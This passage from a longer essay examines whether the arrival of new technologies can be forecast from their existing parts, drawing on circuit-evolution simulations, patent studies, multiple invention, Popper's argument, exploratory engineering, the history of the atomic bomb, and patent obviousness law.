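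Within 250,000 steps, some runs produced a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak reduced the list of needs to those that help with addition, the program produced an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. A circuit of that size, with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, could behave in more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ ways, so random wiring would have had practically no chance of producing an eight-digit adder directly.

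The program succeeded because it could build on simpler circuits. One of these, the "full adder", handles one column of a binary sum by adding two digits and the carry from the column before. When Arthur and Polak removed this circuit from the list of needs but left the larger adders on it, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

The number of possible behaviours helps to explain this. A circuit with *n* inputs and *m* outputs can behave in (2ᵐ)^(2ⁿ) ways. That is 65,536 for the full adder, which has three inputs and two outputs, and about 280 trillion for the two-digit adder, which has four inputs and three outputs. The full adder is clearly much easier to find by random wiring, even though random wiring does not produce all behaviours equally often. Occasionally the program found the two-digit adder before the full adder, using circuits it had kept because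 they came close to being a full adder.

Arthur and Polak see the same pattern in radar, which depended on amplifiers and wave generators, and also on the earlier needs that had led people to build them. This suggests that a forecaster with a list of missing parts could check whether people want each part for another purpose. If they do, somebody will probably pay to develop it. If the part is useful only in the final machine, it may have to wait until someone will pay for the whole project.

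The simulation makes invention easier than it is in reality. The needs are known in advance, the program can measure exactly how close a circuit is to meeting them, and the parts work together perfectly without any integration work. Any logical function can be built from NAND gates, so invention never depends on a new discovery. When Arthur and Polak replaced the useful needs with randomly chosen functions of similar size, the program often failed to produce them, because these functions lacked the repeating patterns that let one adder be built from another.

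Even under these favorable conditions, the timing varied widely between runs. Some runs had a four-digit adder by step 250,000, while others, working from a broad list of needs, took more than 675,000 steps. New circuits also appeared in clusters. Once the program had found a circuit for "or", versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. An observer who knew that every part existed and that the adder was achievable could still have been wrong by a factor of two or three about when it would appear.

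### The long flat stretch

Another model tries to describe the whole history of technology in one equation. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. *The TAP equation* (2022) gives the usual mathematical form of his theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *μ*) *M*ₜ + Σ *αᵢ* C(*M*ₜ, *i*), with *i* running from 2 to *M*ₜ.

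*M*ₜ is the number of different things that exist at time *t*, and *μ* is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of possible groups of *i* of these things, and *αᵢ* is the share of those groups that lead to something new. This share falls as *i* rises because larger groups are harder to put together.

The equation's behavior is easier to see in a simplified version, where nothing disappears and every group of two or more things has a one-in-a-million chance each year of producing a new thing. Ten things form about a thousand groups, so the eleventh thing takes about a thousand years. Adding it doubles the number of groups, so the twelfth takes about 500 years, the thirteenth 250, and so on. The twentieth arrives after nearly 2,000 years in total, and within about two more years the number of things exceeds any limit.

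The theory's supporters are interested in this "hockey stick" curve. According to *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023), the equation was first meant to explain the burst of new goods in the industrial revolution. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) applies it much more widely, claiming that it roughly fits the growing complexity of human tools, of living species, and of atoms and molecules since the beginning of the universe. But if the same curve roughly fits both molecules and stone tools, we learn little from the fit about how people invent things.

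The equation is also nearly useless for dating the explosion. In the continuous version, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a formula for when it happens, in which each additional thing at the start halves the time remaining. In the example above, counting eleven things instead of ten would cut that time from about 2,000 years to about 1,000. Nobody can count a society's technologies that precisely, or even say what should count as one. An error in the success rate also matters, because a rate ten times higher would bring the explosion in a tenth of the time.

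The explosion may not come at all. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* notes that the infinite rise can disappear from some versions of the model once they allow for ageing. In Andrecut's version, innovation spreads over space in waves that can die out locally. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, acknowledges that the equation is "simplistic and deterministic". Qualitatively, the model still shows that a process of combination can go almost nowhere for a very long time and then speed up with no change in its rules. People living through the slow period cannot tell from its pace how much longer it will last.

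### What patents record

Patents provide a way to check how far inventions combine existing technologies. Examiners at the US Patent Office label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used these codes to study the patents granted from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 per cent had at least two. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but that share has since fallen to about 12 per cent.

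Youn and colleagues then found that about 60 per cent of patents brought together a set of codes that no earlier patent had, a proportion that hardly changed in two centuries. The other 40 per cent reused an existing set. Random search would produce far less repetition, so inventors evidently return to combinations that already work. The number of new codes grew along with the number of patents until about 1870 and then grew much more slowly, while patents and combinations kept growing together.

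These results support the view that most patented invention recombines existing technologies. They also fit Weitzman's idea of a bottleneck, because the number of combinations that people actually used rose in step with the number of patents, and stayed far below the number that were possible. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, before one counts any larger groups. (Youn and colleagues note that many possible combinations, such as an espresso-making toothbrush, would not be of much use.)

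The slowdown in new codes is harder to interpret. By this count, inventors had accumulated about 150,000 of the codes by the late nineteenth century, but an engineer of 1890 plainly did not have nine-tenths of the parts of a computer. Part of the explanation may be that when the patent office creates a code, it adds it to all the earlier patents that contain the technology. A component can therefore count as existing before anyone recognised it as one. This makes the data useful for tracing an invention's ancestors, but much less useful for judging what anyone could have foreseen.

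Patent records also leave out some of what matters most about how technologies are made. A patent usually covers something small. Youn and colleagues explain that one cannot patent a jet engine, only its many components. Facts of nature cannot be patented, so the records give little evidence of how often inventors had to wait for a discovery before they could build a new machine. An invention must be non-obvious to qualify for a patent, but the patent office's test for this also has problems.

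Combinations also differ in how unfamiliar they are. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, argues that technological uncertainty comes from inventors working with components and combinations they do not know well. Such experiments lead to less useful inventions on average, but the results vary more, so they include both more failures and more breakthroughs. Suppose a familiar combination always scores 5 for usefulness, while an unfamiliar one scores 0 nine times out of ten and 30 the tenth time. The unfamiliar combination averages only 3, but it is the only one that can score above 5.

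The claim that people can plan the work of combining existing parts looks sound for combinations close to ones that engineers have made before, but weaker for the unfamiliar ones that tend to produce breakthroughs. Fleming's result is only indirect evidence about timing, because it concerns usefulness rather than how long the work took. Still, it would be odd if the work with the least predictable results were the easiest to schedule.

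However, the distance between the combined technologies does not reliably predict an invention's importance. The patent on the basic technique for recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering possible, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class of technology. Similarly, the most influential research papers tend to mix conventional pairings of earlier work with a few unusual ones. Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) found that the unusual pairings are becoming rarer, even though the number of possible ones keeps growing.

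Some researchers try to predict new combinations from networks built from papers or patents. They draw a point for each concept or technology code and join two points when the same document uses both. They train a program on the network as it stood in a past year, and the program ranks the pairs that nobody had yet joined. A common test is how often the program ranks a pair people later joined above one they did not.

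A high score on this test can be misleading. Suppose a program gets the order right 90 per cent of the time on a network with 13 billion pairs. On average, a pair that people later join will still rank below about 1.3 billion pairs that they don't. The program can help a researcher decide where to look, but a forecaster needs much more. Two terms appearing in the same document doesn't show that anyone can build a working machine, and the network has no point for a phenomenon that nobody has discovered.

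### Several inventors at once

If the parts of a new technology are available to everyone, several people should often put them together at about the same time. Brian Potter notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, for example, that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented the jet engine independently in the 1930s.

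The best-known collection of such cases is the list of 148 that Ogburn compiled with his fellow sociologist Dorothy Thomas in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Forecasters can use the list to argue the same, but Ogburn and Thomas also concluded that nobody can know an invention in advance.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that these "multiples" are the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if those rivals had not heard the news and stopped. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. By this account, the knowledge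 and tools are not enough without that attention.

The psychologist Dean Simonton replied that chance can produce lists like these. If many people might make a given invention, each with a small and independent chance of success, and on average one of them succeeds, the number of successes follows the Poisson distribution. About 37 per cent of such inventions then have no inventor, another 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two and 6 per cent have three. Of the inventions that anyone makes, about two-fifths are multiples. We would therefore expect a long list of multiples, with many pairs and few larger groups, even if more than a third of possible inventions never appeared.

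Simonton's work can also support the opposite side. Kelly (2010) thinks history would produce much the same sequence of inventions if it ran again, and cites Simonton's finding that inventors seem interchangeable, almost random. Both readings are fair up to a point, because the model makes individual inventors replaceable but does not make every invention certain. It also does not explain the timing, since nobody could have invented the integrated circuit in 1859, however lucky they were.

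The lists cannot show how common multiples are, because their compilers look only for multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together studies that started from a whole population of papers or patents. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5 per cent over a project's life. In structural biology, different teams worked independently on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases. Among some 6.3 million successful US patent applications, there were only 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02 per cent.

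The patent figure probably understates parallel work, since a rival who had heard that he was too late might never have applied. Even so, these rates are very different from the law professor Mark Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. They differ mostly because Lemley is describing important inventions, while most papers and patents are minor. Clancy concludes that multiples are relatively common only for ideas that people know will be big.

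The Poisson model can accommodate both. If an average of three people succeed at making each possible invention, 84 per cent of the inventions that get made are multiples, and only 5 per cent of the possible ones never appear. If the average is 0.05, multiples fall to about 2.5 per cent, close to the rate in the academic studies, and 95 per cent of possible inventions never appear in the period. So whether an invention is practically inevitable depends on how many capable people are trying to make it, which was many for the telephone and the light bulb but is few for a result about an obscure protein.

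An idea can go undeveloped for a long time when few people are looking. Clancy estimates that if the chance of someone else publishing a neglected idea stayed at 2 or 3 per cent a year, the odds would be better than even that nobody had published it after 20 years. For example, when the Cold War ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for two decades to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, mentions that the forerunners of the maser, a microwave version of the laser, also existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them.

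### Forecasting the function

Rival inventors often reach the same goal by different means, and the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan thought this made forecasting easier. In *Invention and the Patent System* (1964), he distinguishes duplicate inventions, which are the same device made twice, from equivalent inventions, which do the same job in another way. When James Watt found that someone else had patented the use of a crank in a steam engine, he devised a "sun-and-planet" gear to do the same job, and dropped the gear once the patent expired.

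Gilfillan's rule is that forecasters can often predict a function even when they cannot predict the device, because several devices could serve it. A device needs all its parts, but a function needs only one successful device. If five independent approaches each have a 30 per cent chance of working within ten years, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A forecaster who predicted the function would therefore probably be right, even though a prediction of any one device would probably be wrong.

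Substitutes for the parts also make a technology more likely to be possible. If four parts each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all four are ready is 41 per cent. If each part has an independent alternative that is just as likely to be ready, the chance that at least one of the two is ready is 96 per cent, and the chance of filling all four roles rises to 85 per cent. Lists of missing parts tend to leave out such substitutes, so they can make a technology look further away than it is.

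In 1964 Gilfillan complained that nobody properly supported fundamental inventions such as a voice-operated typewriter, a machine that could read print, and a newspaper sent by radio and printed at home. He was right about what people would want. Computers now take dictation and read print, although they are nothing like the typewriters of his day. The home-printed newspaper never became common, but people do get the news at home on a screen, without waiting for a delivery.

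Gilfillan could be confident about functions partly because he thought inventions grow gradually. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) quotes his view that important inventions evolve "by petty accretions", almost like living things, whereas Joseph Schumpeter believed development comes in jumps. Schumpeter said he largely accepted Gilfillan's theory of invention, but did not agree with all its results. Merton also admired the work, though he later criticised its determinist tone and put more weight on lucky accidents.

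The rule is weakest where all the approaches depend on the same missing discovery. Gilfillan mentions that scientists started on five ways of making uranium explosive and completed three. This was a sensible precaution when nobody knew which would work, because the chance that at least one would succeed was much higher than the chance for any single method. But all five relied on nuclear fission, and before it was discovered at the end of 1938, adding more methods to the list would not have improved the odds.

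## Discoveries that no list of parts contains

Someone who tried in 1937 to list the parts of an atomic bomb would have left out nuclear fission, because nobody knew that a heavy nucleus could split in two. At best, they could have listed something like "some reaction that keeps itself going", with no date. This inability to list undiscovered parts is the strongest limit on the argument that a technology is due once its parts exist. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that no method of forecasting can remove it.

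### What nobody can know in advance

Popper made the general argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking theories, such as Karl Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from laws of development. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history, and a theory of history modelled on physics is impossible.

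The argument rests on the claim that we cannot predict the growth of scientific knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, since nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. The internet would then have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

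Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a predictor that must calculate a result cannot have it before the calculation finishes. A faster predictor might reach that result first, but then nobody has predicted the faster one's results. Popper applied the same reasoning to a society of scientists and their machines.

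Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows them now. This does not prove that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can predict what people will come to accept. The objection seems logically sound, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because the article also grants that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge and that this will probably continue.

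Popper's argument leaves room for some forecasts. He said it applies only as far as growing knowledge influences events, and he accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. People can also know when a question will be answered without knowing the answer. Astronomers could plan years ahead to use the eclipse of 29 May 1919 to measure how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, although they could not know the result.

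Engineers, too, often know what they need from a material and how long similar searches have taken, even when they don't know which material will work. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not predicting when a machine based on known facts will be built, even though its builders will learn a good deal along the way.

A sufficiently detailed prediction of a new concept already contains the concept. MacIntyre illustrates this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel later because he has just invented it.

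*After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's study outline of the book, adds MacIntyre's point that people can often explain an innovation afterwards even though they could not have predicted it. He had other reasons for doubting predictions about society, including that people cannot foresee their own later decisions. This affects the delay *D* introduced earlier, because even when all the parts exist, the date may depend on a choice that a government or company has yet to make.

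The wheel story depends on the prediction being detailed. If the prophet had predicted only that one person would some day move a heavy load across flat ground, he would have invented nothing. The English friar Roger Bacon made similar predictions in the thirteenth century, in a passage that Clarke quotes in the chapter reprinted by Fabius Maximus. Bacon wrote of great ships that needed only one man aboard, chariots that moved without animals, and a flying instrument whose pilot beat the air with artificial wings. People later achieved all three capabilities, though the aeroplane does not flap its wings. Bacon gave no dates in the passage and had no basis for any.

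Some capabilities are too strange for anyone to name in advance. *What Science Cannot Know*, in First Things, quotes a passage arguing that we cannot ask questions, let alone answer them, beyond the limits of our concepts. Aristotle, for example, could not have wondered about quantum electrodynamics, the modern theory of light and matter. Clarke thought X-rays were similarly unforeseeable, because even the boldest prophets before 1895 had not suggested looking inside a living body. A method that starts from a stated capability will miss such cases.

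An unknown fact only partly explains Comte's verdict of 1835 that we could never learn the chemistry of the stars. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed in Heidelberg that each chemical element produces its own pattern of lines when a prism spreads out its light.

Clarke excused Comte for not imagining the spectroscope, but the German optician Joseph von Fraunhofer had built one by 1814. He mapped more than 500 dark lines in sunlight and saw lines in the light of bright stars. In 1826 the English scientist Henry Fox Talbot suggested that the spectrum of a flame might reveal what was in it. The instrument was two decades old when Comte wrote, but people still did not understand the lines. A well-read physicist of 1835 might have suspected that Comte was wrong, but could hardly have said when anyone would prove it.

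### Designing from known physics

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler replied to Popper's argument. He accepted that nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge, but argued that engineers can speak of future achievements without paradox because engineering aims at doing, while science aims at knowing. A physicist who already knew the result of next year's experiment would have no need to run it, but an engineer can describe an unbuilt bridge without contradiction, because the design can be finished long before the bridge.

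Drexler turned this into a method, which he later called exploratory engineering. The designer uses only physical laws and material properties that experiments have established, but may describe a device that no existing factory could make. Wherever the data are uncertain, the designer leaves a wide margin. If a part might have only a third of its estimated strength, the design should still work. The designer also chooses whatever is easiest to analyse, even if something else would perform better. If the design works on paper under these constraints, at least one device with the intended capability is possible.

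Drexler's method reverses the mistake that Newcomb and Bickerton made. The failure of one design proves little about other designs, but one design that works is enough to prove that the capability is possible, provided the calculation includes everything that matters.

That condition is hard to check for a machine unlike any yet built. Drexler designed machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to do this, and Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rate of such a system. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. This does not refute him, because he had shown at most what engineers could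 eventually build. His designs left open which tools they should build first, what the work would cost and who would want to pay for it.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends exploratory engineering against the claim that it never works. Its first example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher. In 1903 he worked out how a rocket moves and calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could take a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. The other example is Clarke's proposal to relay radio and television around the world with three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator. By Epoch AI's count, he was about 19 years early.

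Both men were right about what was possible and partly wrong about how it would happen. The German V-2 rocket that reached space in 1944 burned alcohol, and no hydrogen-fuelled rocket flew successfully until 1963. Clarke expected his relay stations to have crews, partly to replace the vacuum tubes. The transistor, invented two years after his proposal, helped make the crews unnecessary. Later discoveries and inventions often make a capability easier to achieve without invalidating the original proof that it is possible. A claim about feasibility can therefore remain true despite surprises that would make a cost estimate or predicted date wrong.

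Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples and that the record might look much worse if anyone could see all the failed attempts. It claims only that the method can reveal a plausible engineering pathway, given enough resources, not when the technology will exist. But it proposes going further, by having researchers pick a technology, assume a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities, and estimate how long they would take to develop it. This is the delay *D* again, and the physics alone is not enough to estimate it without evidence about how long such work takes.

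### Fission, before and after

Atomic energy provides a fairly clean test, because we know the month in which the missing fact was discovered. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, nearly seventy times the energy of a proton from a 250,000-volt machine. But only about one proton in a billion caused a split, so the beam used about 15 million times as much energy as the reactions released.

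Contrary to Clarke's account, each successful split released more energy than it took to start, but Rutherford had no reaction that would start others.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in The Times and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an atom of some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. If each reaction caused fewer than one further reaction on average, the chain would die out.

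When Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, he knew how the element had to behave, but not which element would behave that way, or whether any would. He spent years on candidates such as beryllium and indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there no longer seemed to be any point in keeping it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up their work on uranium, which turned out to be the element he needed. They had found that bombarding it with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy.

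Nobody could have predicted from the evidence of 1933 when the atomic bomb would be built. H. G. Wells had set the release of atomic energy in 1933 in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), but he had no more basis for choosing that year than any other. A forecaster could only have guessed how often physicists make discoveries of this size and assigned every year about the same small chance. Laboratory results did not help either. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began splitting uranium in 1934 without realising it, and when the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, hardly anyone pursued the idea.

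Soon after the discovery, over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was splitting and releasing about 200 million electronvolts. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had found that each fission also released more than one neutron, as Szilard's chain reaction required. These findings were still not enough to predict when nuclear energy could be used. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of a possible uranium bomb that might be too heavy for an aeroplane to carry.

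The weight depended on the critical mass. Fission produces neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but they escape through its surface. The law of cubes and squares that Newcomb used against the aeroplane helps the designer here, because in a big enough lump more neutrons cause fission than escape. The critical width varies inversely with the chance that a neutron will cause fission, so the critical mass varies inversely with the cube of that chance. A physicist who overestimates that chance by a factor of two will calculate a mass eight times too small.

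In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. Their estimate of about 600 grams was far too low because they had assumed too high a chance of fission, but it turned a vague possibility into a definite engineering problem. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the committee built on their work and estimated a critical mass of ten kilograms.

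*Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb*, finished in July 1941, reads much like a staged forecast. It describes the bomb as two pieces of uranium-235, each below the critical size, which a double gun would fire together. A factory would separate the uranium-235, about one part in 140 of natural uranium, by passing a uranium gas through very fine gauze. The committee said it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but it now concluded that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 unless a major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose.

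The United States took over most of the work. It tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The table compares the British estimates with the Hiroshima bomb.

| | MAUD Committee, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) | about 64 kg, not fully separated |
| Explosive force | 1,800 tons of TNT | about 15,000 tons |
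| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | about $500 million for the gas-diffusion plant alone |
| Material for the first bomb | end of 1943 | July 1945 |

The date was the most accurate of these estimates. The committee allowed about 30 months and the work took 48, or 1.6 times as long, while the main plant cost about 25 times the estimate. The committee had warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb equally, and the US Army did not put General Leslie Groves in charge until September 1942, 14 months after the report. Counting from then would make the date almost right, but it would be too generous because much research was done in the meantime and the Americans spent far more than the committee had thought necessary.

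The committee also misjudged where the difficulties lay. It thought that finer gauze would probably need only a little development, and it called the separation method not unduly difficult as chemical engineering. But problems with making the porous barrier delayed the diffusion plant for years, and the Americans had to combine three methods of separation to get enough uranium. In 1944 physicists also discovered that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun design, so they had to develop another way to set off the plutonium bomb. Builders can keep to a schedule despite such surprises if they have several routes and a great deal of money.

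In Washington, Vannevar Bush had just received a disappointing report on uranium from the National Academy of Sciences. Several days later, he and his colleague James Conant received a draft of the British report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Bush asked for another review, partly to check the British results, according to a government history published by OSTI, the information office of the US Department of Energy. The new committee's report on uranium-235, dated 6 November 1941, assessed the bomb's chance of success, its destructive effect and the time it would take (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The committee estimated that bombs might be available in quantity in three or four years if the country put every possible effort into them. The first bombs were ready in a little under four years.

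We can't judge how accurate such forecasts usually are from one success in a project that became famous because it succeeded. But the case does show that the discovery changed what forecasters could do. In 1937 nobody had grounds to predict 1945 rather than 1985, but by 1941 two committees, using measured quantities and a stated method, had given dates that were less than two years off.

These dates were also partly plans, because the people who gave them were urging their governments to do the work. In Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had made the discovery, army officials decided early in 1942 that a bomb could not come in time to affect the war, and they gave the research little support. German physicists still had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. They had started from much the same published physics as the British and the Americans, so the date depended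 on how much governments decided to spend as well as on the known facts.

Clarke's guess that atomic energy would have taken most of a century without the war supports the same point, though that seems long for a reactor. The Paris group had applied for patents on atomic power by May 1939. The first chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, needed about 400 tons of graphite and uranium stacked in a squash court, which a peacetime government or a large company could have afforded. Without a war, though, probably no one in the 1940s would have paid for the factories that separated uranium-235.

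### Uses that nobody listed

Even when a device exists, people may not know what it is for. The laser was one of the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's main examples of this in his mid-1990s essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. Lasers are now used in surgery, printing, navigation, precise measurement and music players, and they send most long-distance telephone and internet traffic through glass fibres. But the patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on the laser because they saw no relevance to telephones. Their view was more reasonable than it sounds, since the first laser worked in 1960 and nobody made fibre clear enough for long distances until 1970.

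Stuart Kauffman, the biologist behind the "adjacent possible", thinks that no one could list such uses even in principle. He asks how many uses there are for a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and each new situation may suggest another. There is no rule that generates the complete list. Without such a list, Kauffman argues, nobody can assign probabilities to what will happen next, because they do not know the full set of possibilities. (One can work out the odds for a coin only because it has two sides.)

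He also tells a story about the first tractors. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis the engineers tried, until somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. The designers had listed the engine as a source of power and had not thought of using its stiffness.

This is a serious problem for predicting everything that will follow from a new device. It matters less for predicting when a specified capability will arrive, because the forecaster can work back from the goal to the parts and needs to find only one route that works. An engineer who wanted to send thousands of telephone calls down a single fibre could have specified what the light source had to do without knowing that the same device would one day read music from a disc.

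Unforeseen uses like those in Kauffman's examples still affect when a technology arrives. The tractor's builders would have listed a stronger chassis as a missing part, although they already had something that could do the job. An unforeseen use can also bring a component more money and customers than its inventors expected, so that it improves sooner. Both effects would make a forecast based on a careful list of missing parts too late, while an undiscovered obstacle, like the stray neutrons in plutonium, would make it too early. The forecaster cannot know which error will be larger, and has to allow for both in the range of dates.

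## Why a combination looks obvious afterwards

Once a machine works, people often say that it was only a combination of things that already existed. This observation helps a forecaster only if somebody could have made it beforehand. In 1942, for example, US government experts doubted that a new battery made from well-known materials would work. When the inventor sued for payment in the 1960s, the government's lawyers argued that the battery was at most a trivial change to old designs.

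Patent courts regularly settle disagreements like this, because nobody may patent an obvious step. They ask whether a skilled person could have planned the step from what people knew at the time. A forecaster asks nearly the same question, but the courts ask it after the event, which makes it harder to answer fairly.

### The person of ordinary skill

Congress wrote the American test for obviousness into law in 1952. An inventor cannot get a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", meaning an ordinary practitioner of the field. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), a court establishes what people already knew, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was, and then decides whether the difference was obvious.

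Courts judge whether an invention is obvious from the viewpoint of an imaginary practitioner. They assume this person has ordinary talent but knows all the relevant patents and publications, which no real engineer does. They also assume some initiative. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the US Supreme Court described "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton".

The KSR case was about an accelerator pedal. Carmakers were replacing the cable between pedal and engine with a computer, which needs an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Adjustable pedals and suitable sensors both existed. Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with the sensor on a fixed pivot, and Teleflex, which held the rights, sued its competitor KSR. But an earlier adjustable pedal already had a fixed pivot, and an earlier patent recommended mounting the sensor on a part that doesn't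 move, so that its wires wouldn't chafe. The Court unanimously found the combination obvious, reasoning that joining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the results are predictable.

This rule does not make every combination of known parts obvious. The Court noted that nearly all inventions rely on building blocks discovered long before, so a court should also look for a reason to combine them as the inventor did. Carmakers' demand for electronic pedals was such a reason. The Court therefore accepts the first part of the argument about existing parts, that new machines come from old components, but under its rule skilled people can plan a combination only if they have a reason to try it and can predict the result.

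Older cases help show what "predictable" means. One patent combined a paving machine with a radiant heater, and each did what it would have done alone. Another inventor made a quick-drying ink by choosing a solvent from a published list of boiling points, a choice the Court compared to putting the last piece into a jigsaw puzzle. In both cases, people could have predicted what the whole would do from what they knew about each part.

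People can also predict how long some searches will take without knowing which option will work. The judges in KSR said that if a problem has a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try them all, and success is then probably the result of ordinary work. Someone with ten promising solvents who can test one a week will finish in ten weeks. With a million candidates and no theory to narrow them down, the same person could not usefully predict when the search would end.

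The appeals court in the KSR case had applied a stricter test, which required specific evidence from before the invention of a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the parts. Judges had developed this test largely to guard against hindsight. The Supreme Court objected to applying it rigidly, because in many fields people rarely write about obvious techniques or combinations. Both concerns are reasonable. A court that requires a written record will miss common knowledge that nobody wrote down, but without that requirement it may credit people with knowledge they never had.

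Court decisions are a poor measure of predictability. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* points out that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". It finds that similar decision-makers disagree strikingly often, and finds no evidence that those with technical training are better at judging what an ordinary practitioner would have thought. Rulings also shift over time. Mojibi's *An Empirical Study of the Effect of KSR v. Teleflex* found that courts became more likely to call patents obvious after the 2007 decision, but Mandel's later data suggest that they have since drifted back.

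The level of ordinary skill also rises as tools improve. In 1966 the Supreme Court said that anyone seeking a patent must take into account how far technology has advanced. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how AI tools might affect ordinary skill. If a program that reliably predicts how materials behave becomes standard equipment, some combinations that once required invention will become routine engineering. A program that only suggests more combinations would raise the level of skill less, since somebody would still have to find out which ones work.

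### Needs and failures

A judge who knows little about batteries or pedals can still look at how people in the trade behaved. Geers (2010) quotes a 1960 ruling in which Judge Learned Hand warned that judges who decide unaided whether an "assemblage of old factors" was obvious substitute their own ignorance for the knowledge of people familiar with the subject. The *Graham* decision therefore allows evidence such as commercial success, a long-felt but unsolved need, and the failure of others.

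A long-felt need shows that people had a reason to try. If the parts were also available and capable people kept failing, the combination was probably not obvious. Commercial success is weaker evidence because a low price or good advertising can also make a product sell well.

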